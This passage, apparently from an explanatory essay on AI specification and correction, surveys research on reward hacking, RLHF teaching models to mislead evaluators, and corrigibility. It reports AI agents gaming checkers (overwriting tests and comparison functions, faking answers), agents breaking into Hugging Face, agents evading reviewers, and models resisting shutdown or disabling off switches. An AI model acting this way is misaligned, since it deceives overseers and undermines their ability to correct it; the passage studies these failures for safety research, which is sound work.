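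The loop did less well on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks. Over 77 tasks, Gemini's successful attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, the fixer added a test that caught agents that faked their results, but the test also rejected a legitimate way to improve the model. Zhong and colleagues point out that some tasks can't be fixed this way. One requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and the checker can't distinguish this from an ordinary deletion.

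Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the loop in October. They first moved the checker to a separate sandbox that receives only the files the agent is supposed to produce. Each patch then has to accept a stored collection of honest solutions as well as a new honest attempt. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacked the results:

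| State of the checker | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded when Opus 5 could read the checker's code | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to its own sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

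The researchers told Opus 5 to cheat, so these figures measure how easily it could game the checks, not how often it would do so unprompted.

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether successive revisions help. Fewer attacks succeeded at each point they measured than at the one before, and honest work hardly suffered. When a fixer instead received up to 15 attacks together and patched the checker once, 24.5% of later attacks succeeded, about twice as many as after 15 separate rounds.

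One task, in which the agent must fix a bug in an astronomy program, shows why. The early attacks replaced the tests that came with the program, so the fixer wrote new ones and kept them out of the agent's reach. The next attack disabled the library function that these tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. Later attacks faked the answers to particular tests, skipped tests or ended the program early. After the last patch, all three of Opus 5's attempts failed, even though it could read the checker's code, while all three of its attempts against the checker that had received one large repair succeeded.

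Most of the gain came early, and the ten rounds after round 5 reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks by only one percentage point. Attackers who could read the checker's code still succeeded 63.1% of the time at the end. Coding agents can often read the tests they have to pass, and a system that makes thousands of attempts in training may learn a lot about a checker without seeing its code.

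The patches carried over from a weaker model to a stronger one. A developer may therefore be able to use the current model to prepare a specification for the next one, as long as the next model doesn't find a kind of attack that the current one can't.

### Forbidding the trick

A much easier revision is to tell the model not to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues tried two such instructions in their security challenges. The plain one told models to solve each challenge legitimately, without looking for the answer online or in the test's files. It reduced attempts to cheat from 33.0% of tasks to 18.6%. The severe one listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. It reduced attempts to 8.5%. Neither instruction reduced the share of challenges that models solved honestly.

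Even under the severe instruction, eight of the 22 models passed at least one challenge by cheating. Much of the remaining cheating had moved from searching the web to looking through the test's own files. The plain instruction seems to have backfired for Gemini 3 Flash, whose attempts to cheat rose from 30.4% of tasks to 69.6%, but fell to zero under the severe instruction.

Roth and colleagues got a similar result in their games. Models used shortcuts less often when told to follow the rules, and even less often when told not to exploit unintended behaviour, but the rate didn't reach zero.

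Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wrote prohibitions that named the exact shortcut in each setting. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only slightly in coding tasks where one of the tests was wrong. They warn that the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because people writing real instructions don't know every available shortcut. A prohibition therefore has the same weakness as the vacuum owner's rule about old dust.

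### Letting the system report a bad specification

Prohibitions work less well when the task is impossible to do properly. If passing a test requires a wrong answer, an agent that obeys every rule will fail, and it may have no way to explain why. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were working on many tasks that no model had ever solved.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't do. In the setting with the empty file, this brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. It worked less well in the coding settings. Across the settings with an impossible task, the instruction clearly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but it made little difference to the others or slightly increased their gaming.

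Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a way to report the fault instead. The study used nine programming problems whose tests were defective, either because they rejected valid solutions or because their data was wrong. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of these conditions:

| What the agent received | Runs with gaming |
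|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to game the tests | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting faulty tests | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming | 9.7% |
| The reporting tool and the policy | 5.3% |

The tool and policy together eliminated gaming in six of the eight models. The remaining cases came from two Gemini models, one of which, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had gamed more than usual when given only the tool or only the policy. The agents solved about as many problems with the tool and policy (52.5%) as without them (50.6%), so they weren't giving up instead of gaming.

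Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the actual defect, and most of these also said how to fix it. This saves whoever wrote the specification much of the diagnosis that a shop owner has to do when a customer complains about a double charge.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. All nine problems came from one benchmark, and Gomez left out models that already rarely gamed them, so 23.6% is higher than a typical rate. The prompt also told agents that reporting a fault was always better than gaming the tests, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction.

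Gaming was close to zero on nine similar problems with correct tests, so for these models, correcting a faulty test should remove most of the gaming on that problem. But an agent reports a fault when the fault blocks its progress, and a test that accepts bad work doesn't block it the way a test that rejects correct work does. The agent that wrote a lookup table instead of a compiler passed the tests it could see, so it had no obstacle to report.

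## What if people cannot see that the result is bad?

An agent that passes a faulty test has nothing to report, so a person has to notice that its work is bad. But people may see only part of the result, or see all of it and not recognise the fault. In either case, they have no reason to revise anything, even if they could do it quickly and well.

### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth grants that trial and repair works in most fields but explains why he expects it to fail for advanced AI. He argues that people will probably survive if they can see an AI system's problems and fix them one after another. The dangerous cases are therefore mostly those in which people cannot do this, and he concludes that researchers who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on them.

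People already knew of two ways the loop could break. AI might improve so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or a system might behave well in tests to deceive the people running them. Wentworth thinks some simpler failures are harder to avoid.

In his first example, a software executive worried about errors in the company's product pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on her dashboard and docks their pay when more do. The developers soon stop their code from reporting errors. The product now fails silently. Customers are no better off, and later they are probably worse off because undetected faults pile up. This can happen without any developer setting out to deceive her, since the bonus favours whoever's code reports the fewest errors.

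Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. People judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they approve of. This fixes some of the problems people notice. But people also approve of bad outputs when they overlook the fault, so training favours faults of that kind. The model doesn't have to be clever for this to happen, because people overlook some mistakes systematically. For this reason Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among the alignment methods he knows.

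He considers the obvious reply that companies create incentives to hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that the problems often come out only after a disaster, and that people with twentieth-century technology would have found it hard to wipe themselves out.

People can also miss a problem that nobody has an incentive to hide. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model how to build a cheap fusion generator in his garage. The generator works as promised, and he publishes the plans. Somebody could easily turn the design into a bomb, but he never asked about that. Testing the generator as a source of power wouldn't have revealed the danger.

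Wentworth argues that people who need an AI to tell them what to ask may be unable to judge its advice. In Wentworth's story, a medieval lord watches an enemy strain water through dung and mix the product with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could make the powder himself, but he would be handling explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. Hiring an expert would leave him with the same problem, because people who know little about a subject have trouble telling good experts from bad ones.

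Other harms take too long to appear in a laboratory test of ordinary length. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use.

### Proxies that come apart

The last part of Wentworth's argument comes from *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, which Wentworth quotes at length. In Christiano's example, anyone who wants to persuade a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. The same difference separates many other pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising somebody's wealth on paper and giving them more real control over resources.

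Trial and error makes people much better at improving what they can measure. At first this is useful, since reported crime usually falls when crime falls. As the methods grow more powerful, the measurements stop reflecting what people want. Police forces that want fewer complaints end up hiding their failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers only make them feel that their money is having an effect.

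Christiano expects people to notice problems with the proxies and improve them for a while. Eventually, he expects this work to become too complicated for human reasoning, so that it too has to be done by trial and error, aiming at something easy to measure. The vacuum cleaner's owner can still lift the rug and look, but in Christiano's scenario she would depend on a rug-inspection service that had learned which reports keep its customers happy. He thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

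This is a forecast about whole societies, and nobody can test it directly. The first step is familiar from ordinary institutions. The last step, in which people lose the ability to check by any other means, is more doubtful.

### Does revision have to work or fail?

The best objection, in a reader's comment, is that Wentworth set up a false choice between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. On this view, people's ability to correct AI is a matter of degree. They survive if that ability is above some threshold, and RLHF might help them reach the threshold if they don't overuse RLHF.

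Wentworth replied that ordinary business already involves a lot of iteration, as customers complain, engineers log bugs, and companies train away the visible faults. If this is enough, he argued, people will survive without extra research on RLHF, and if it isn't, a little more iteration will almost never change the outcome. The reader disagreed, saying there could be cases in between. RLHF might work only because researchers had studied it in advance, or it might fail early enough for them to develop something better.

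The underlying disagreement is about probabilities. Wentworth thought that relying on iteration would almost certainly fail to align advanced AI. The reader found it odd that he supported this by quoting Christiano, who considers the effect far less important. Wentworth's examples show that iteration can fail in several ways, but they can't show how likely each one is, so they don't justify near-certainty.

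Wentworth accepted someone else's correction that the argument depends on whether people get enough rounds of revision before an irreversible catastrophe, so it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Slow progress gives people more rounds but doesn't guarantee enough, particularly if the systems keep changing. Another reader doubted that the alternative, a precise formal statement of what people want, would avoid the problem, since researchers would have to revise that too after seeing what it did.

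Christiano himself thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments even if they must get the most dangerous system right the first time. They can build small models of a failure and find out which methods expose it, so they may be able to find a problem in the laboratory that is hidden in ordinary use. He worries more that nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system.

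### When the log leaves something out

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the software executive's problem. A person compares two runs of an AI system but sees only part of each, such as a log. She works out what probably happened and prefers the run that seems better. Ordinary RLHF treats her choice as if she had seen both runs in full.

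Let G(s) be the true value of a run s, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability she gives to a run s′ after observing o. If run s produces the observation o, the value that RLHF learns for s is

G_obs(s) = B(s₁ | o) × G(s₁) + B(s₂ | o) × G(s₂) + …

with one term for every run that she thinks might have happened. This is how good the run looks to her. Training on her choices then produces whatever behaviour looks best on average.

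In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a few characters to its command to discard any error message. The person dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 1 point more than a visible one.

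Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). She therefore estimates the value of the result at −2, the average of the two.

| | CUDA installs | CUDA fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown, true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
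| Errors hidden, as it looks to her | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is the worse policy by half a point, but it looks a full point better, so training favours it. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same mistaken impression more precisely.

The person can prevent this by being more suspicious. If she thinks the chance that a silent log hides a failure is above five in six, she rates silence below an admitted failure, and the agent does best by showing its errors. But suspicion can lead to a worse result when the agent has nothing to hide. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers, for 1 point. If she is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, she values stopping at −4.4. The agent instead attempts the installation in full view, which is worth −2.5 on average, because this proves that it has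 hidden nothing.

Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful proof "overjustification", and neither requires the system to intend anything. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if each run always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

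They also trained agents in this setting with a simulated person. The agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicts. In a similar example about overjustification, the prediction failed at only four of the settings they tried.

Lang and colleagues then gave the training method a correct model of what the person could see and believed. In three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen badly, the agent now chose the best policy, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. The agent still chose badly in the fourth case, the one in the table. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The person's choices therefore can't show how much she values each kind of success separately, and all her feedback is consistent with her loving it when the agent suppresses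 errors. She would have to see the command itself to rule that out.

These are tiny examples in which the researchers specified what the person believes. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't hold a complete set of beliefs about a complicated system, which makes the repair harder to apply than the diagnosis.

### Training that made evaluators worse

An early real instance occurred in 2017, when Christiano and his colleagues were training a simulated robot hand on people's choices between short video clips. The hand hovered in front of a ball, and people missed the error because they couldn't judge depth. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

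*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. The researchers used ordinary RLHF, whereas earlier studies had mostly instructed or trained models to mislead. They then measured how well people could judge the results.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of whom worked as teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and 10 students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more when they were right. They didn't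 know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, models that learn to predict human judgments. One learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the AI when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

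| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were hardly more accurate. When the models were trained with the specific reward, evaluators misjudged their work more than half the time.

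The evaluators hadn't become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The fault lay in rewarding answers that looked right, since a model trained instead on whether its answers were correct became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves when they defended a wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was harder to read, so students had to rely on tests. Their wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, while wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared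 with 58.3% for the earlier program, but still got past its evaluator.

Both models were small even for 2024, and three minutes isn't long enough to read several thousand words carefully. On the reading task, the evaluators were already wrong about 40% of the time before any RLHF. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so these failures were hidden only from people in a hurry. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who check AI work for a living are often in a hurry too. Training on approval can also produce faults that people notice within days, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery.

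Wen and colleagues also tested a method that looks for hidden problems in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with ordinary RLHF. This weakens Christiano's hope somewhat, because a method that detects a failure created on purpose may miss one that arose unintentionally.

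### How often do people miss faulty AI work?

Some recent measurements come from medicine, where clinicians now often edit AI-drafted text. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from imaginary patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and put errors in four of the replies. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error.

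An AI system's answer can also make people worse at a job they do well alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. They believed an AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

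Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft mentioned a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who used the draft, five deleted these mentions and the least experienced left them in.

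People seem to find it harder to notice that something is missing. *For the record* suggests this is because readers have to think of the missing item with nothing on the page to prompt them. The shop owner's first instruction had this kind of gap, and she read it without seeing anything wrong.

As far as the studies describe, none of these medical systems was searching for errors that its reviewers would miss, so the error rates show how people handle ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the rates would be higher for a system trained on those reviewers' approval.

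### Inspecting the result before acting

If a bad result would be irreversible, people might review a prediction of it before the AI system acts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the word "genie" for an AI system that carries out one command and then waits for the next. A genie with a preview would describe the likely outcome of a command and ask the user to confirm it before proceeding. King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, could have learned from a preview that this included his food and withdrawn the wish.

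A preview lets people see the predicted result before the AI acts, so a failed round does almost no harm. This works only if the prediction is accurate and includes whatever is wrong. If a preview of the shop's new checkout showed orders going through smoothly but left out customers' bank statements, the owner would approve it. Similarly, a preview of Wentworth's generator would show a lit house without revealing what is wrong with the generator.

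Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a deeper problem in an essay of the same year, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. If a machine searches a vast number of possible futures for one that people will approve on inspection, the search selects for passing that inspection. Some futures pass because they are good. Others, which Armstrong calls marketing worlds, pass because they happen to look good. A siren world is worse, because some intelligence has designed it to look attractive on inspection when it is actually terrible.

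A small calculation shows how the size of the search matters. Suppose one plan in 100 is good and looks like an 8 out of 10, one in 10,000 is bad but looks like a 10 out of 10, and the rest are bad and look bad.

- If the machine searches 500 random plans, there is a 99% chance that they include a good one and only about a 5% chance that they include a bad one that looks perfect. The best-looking plan is usually good.
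- If it searches 100,000 plans, there will be about ten bad ones that look perfect, and the best-looking plan is almost certainly one of them.
- If it stops at the first plan that looks like 8 or better, that plan is good about 99% of the time, however many others it could have searched.

The people inspecting the plans are equally skilled in all three cases. But a preview is fairly good evidence about a plan that somebody proposed for other reasons, and poor evidence about one that a powerful search picked because it would preview well. Stopping the search early avoids most marketing worlds, but it doesn't help against a siren world, because the designer can make sure that plan comes first.

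### What more checking can fix

Whether extra checking helps depends on why people missed the failure. If the harm appears late, as it did with leaded petrol, more inspectors on the day of release won't catch it. Somebody has to monitor the product for years and limit its use during that time. A developer who releases a new model every year, each with a fault that takes ten years to show, will have about ten faulty models in use before the first complaint.

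If reviewers lack knowledge or time, more checking can help a great deal, especially when they can look up the truth. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts of company accounts that contained planted errors. The reviewer could look up lines of the original statement one at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The experiment counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking every line saves time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts are faulty.

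Most work has no original to compare it with. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, human peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in scientific manuscripts, and that training helped little. The best AI reviewers may now do better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems detected 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. But two openly available systems built to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all the errors planted in those papers.

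Combining different reviewers helps because they miss different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. He didn't count false alarms, which would probably also increase with more systems.

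Extra checking helps least when training has selected a failure because reviewers miss it. On the reading task with the specific reward, RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that one evaluator accepted from 41% to 65%. If a second evaluator checked every answer and the two erred independently, both would accept about 42% of the wrong ones (0.65 × 0.65), roughly the same share that one evaluator accepted before training. Two real people would probably accept more, because training favours mistakes that people in general overlook. AI judges also share blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which a panel of nine made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes.

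A system can also learn from checks what to hide. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had been told to avoid detection. When these agents received detailed verdicts from AI reviewers, the reviewers missed a larger share of their exploits. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training, as Zhao and colleagues did with their hidden tests, but developers then have to resist training away any problems those checks reveal.

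Adding a different kind of check helps more than repeating the same one. Ten more people watching the video of the robot hand would have made the same mistake, whereas the white lines gave every viewer the missing information about depth. But the researchers knew to add the lines only because somebody had already noticed the mistake.

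## Will the system accept a new specification?

After someone notices a mistake and writes a better specification, the system still has to run on it. This step is trivial with ordinary software. The shop's owner stops the old checkout program and starts the new one, and the old program cannot prevent her. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that this may stop being true once a system can foresee its own replacement and act on that prediction.

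### Why a fixed objective is hard to replace

Suppose an AI system picks the actions that lead to the highest expected value of a function U, and its programmers realise that they should have given it a different function, U*. The system may understand the mistake, but it still compares its options by U. A future in which it pursues U* normally scores lower by U than one in which it keeps pursuing U, so the best plan by U may include hiding the mistake or keeping the programmers away from the code.

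The vacuum cleaner's first rule gave one point for each gram of dust collected. If dumping and re-collecting dust earns 500 points a day and normal cleaning earns 20, the owner's correction would lower the machine's score under the old rule by 480 points a day. A machine that could predict the correction would score higher under that rule by locking its settings panel. It wouldn't need a survival instinct or any dislike of the owner to do this. The ordinary agent in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds had neither, and it disabled its off switch.

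Some learning methods avoid part of the problem by accident. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, values each action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards. This calculation ignores the possibility that somebody will rewrite the agent's software, so it gives the agent no reason to prevent a rewrite.

A system might instead aim to carry out whatever its current instruction is. If the shop's owner says "retry failed payments" and later says "stop retrying", such a system has no reason to defend the first instruction once the second arrives. It can still do harm before then. An agent told to finish a job overnight without interruption might cut off the owner's remote access, so her order to stop would never reach it.

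Soares and colleagues therefore require more of a corrigible system than obeying the orders it receives. By their definition, it tolerates and preferably helps people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

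### Rewarding a system for shutting down

Programmers could add penalties for deceiving them or for blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues object that the system would still score better if its programmers wrongly believed that its current objective, U, was what they wanted. A penalty for deception would only lead the system to look for ways to influence them that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that has no incentive to look for such ways.

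They study a simple case, a button that tells the system to shut down, and ask how many points it should get for complying. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. By giving up 1 point of work, the system can hide a fault, which cuts that chance to 10%, or cause alarm, which raises it to 90%. As in their model, it loses the point only if nobody presses the button. The table shows the points it can expect:

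| Points for shutting down | Does neither | Hides a fault | Causes alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down earns the system less reward than carrying on, it does best by hiding the fault, and if shutting down earns more, it does best by frightening people into pressing the shutdown button. Both incentives disappear when the two rewards are equal.

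The value of carrying on changes as the system works, so the reward for shutting down has to change too. Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts this reward continually. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their model, a system built on a variation of this method shuts down when told to and won't give up any of its work just to make the shutdown button more or less likely to be pressed.

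The system also won't sacrifice any of its work to keep the button effective. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery stop on command takes even slightly more effort, the system leaves that feature out, because the adjustment makes up for the bad shutdown that would follow. Armstrong's version avoids this fault, but Soares and colleagues say it still leads a system to act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

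A system built on their variation also values each plan as if nobody will press the button, which leads to odd behaviour. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average, but the system can build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the system values the plan at 10 points. A system that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after each bad outcome to make people press it.

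Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal met all their requirements. Nayebi has since proved, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), that a small set of utility functions guarantees corrigibility in a one-round version of the problem. The proof assumes that the system already has those functions, so developers would still have to get them into a trained model.

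### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a different kind of system, a robot that aims to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her what it proposes and wait. If she knows what is good for her, she lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0.

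Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting never does worse than the better of the other two options. In symbols, with E for the average over everything that the robot thinks possible,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

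This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Waiting benefits the robot only because it learns about U from her decision. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth between −2 and 0, and the robot would do at least as well by switching itself off.

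### A certain robot and a fallible person

If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting at once is worth 10. Waiting is worth less than that if there is any chance that the person will switch the robot off by mistake, and the same if there is none.

A system that literally optimises a score treats that score as all that matters, so a person's attempt to switch it off gives it no evidence about whether the score is right. This is true even when its programmers have made a mistake in the score.

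Human error also weakens the case for waiting when the robot is unsure. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting in the original example is worth 6 − 14e. The table compares this with two more confident robots, again with +10 for a good action and −20 for a bad one:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, no human error | Waiting, 10% error | Waiting, 25% error |
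|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 |

A robot that is 60% confident should wait for its human overseer unless she errs more than 43% of the time, while one that is 95% confident should act without her even if she errs only 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where people err mostly when little is at stake.

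A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure of what people want, because a robot that has no information about this can't choose a useful action to propose.

The result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a robot with the right aims to resist shutdown.

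*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can make a robot disregard an order to stop, even if the robot is still unsure how much its actions are worth to the person. The robot doesn't know a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, so either 2 or −50, and a safe one is always worth 1. But one robot in ten has a plus sign in place of the minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the value of stopping, so the robot can only interpret an order to stop as the person's mistake.

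The person loses 50 points when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, and she can never gain more than 2, so she would be better off without the robot. Carey then makes the robot obey any shutdown order automatically, whatever it calculates. She can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway, which is worth 0.9 points on average. This works until a faulty robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which she can give a shutdown order.

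### Would designers simply correct a bad objective?

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued publicly about this with Stuart Russell, co-author of the vacuum-cleaner chapter and of *The Off-Switch Game*. The dispute began with an article in which LeCun and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. The Next Web (2019) reported on the dispute that October, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook thread.

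Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off, and it has a button that disables that person, the best policy for getting coffee includes pressing the button, even if nobody has programmed in a desire for power. Zador objected that attacking people is rarely a good strategy, since they retaliate, but Russell's claim was only about the simple case he had defined.

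LeCun thought designers would have to be very foolish to build such a robot without safeguards, or without a way to add new ones. His best argument was that people already correct objectives that turn out badly. Societies do it with laws, and engineers can do it more easily with machines because they can change the objective directly. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

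Russell thought this example proved his point. Competent people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions, which LeCun had said only fools would do. They had changed the objective, but the system still belonged to a company whose own fixed objective was profit. He compared this with fossil-fuel companies, which had foreseen global warming decades earlier and campaigned successfully against being corrected.

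By the end, LeCun suggested they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a very powerful system whose objective they can't change. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, added that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

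The Facebook example is good evidence that companies can revise an objective when the system doesn't interfere. It doesn't show what happens when a system does interfere, and we can't tell from Russell's coffee robot how often that will happen. LeCun also observed in 2019 that almost no AI system was autonomous, since engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their task without further regard to the objective. That was reasonable then, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 found their own ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Some recent language models have also interfered with shutdown or retraining in artificial tests, though researchers disagree about the cause and about how far the results apply to ordinary use.

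### The regret button

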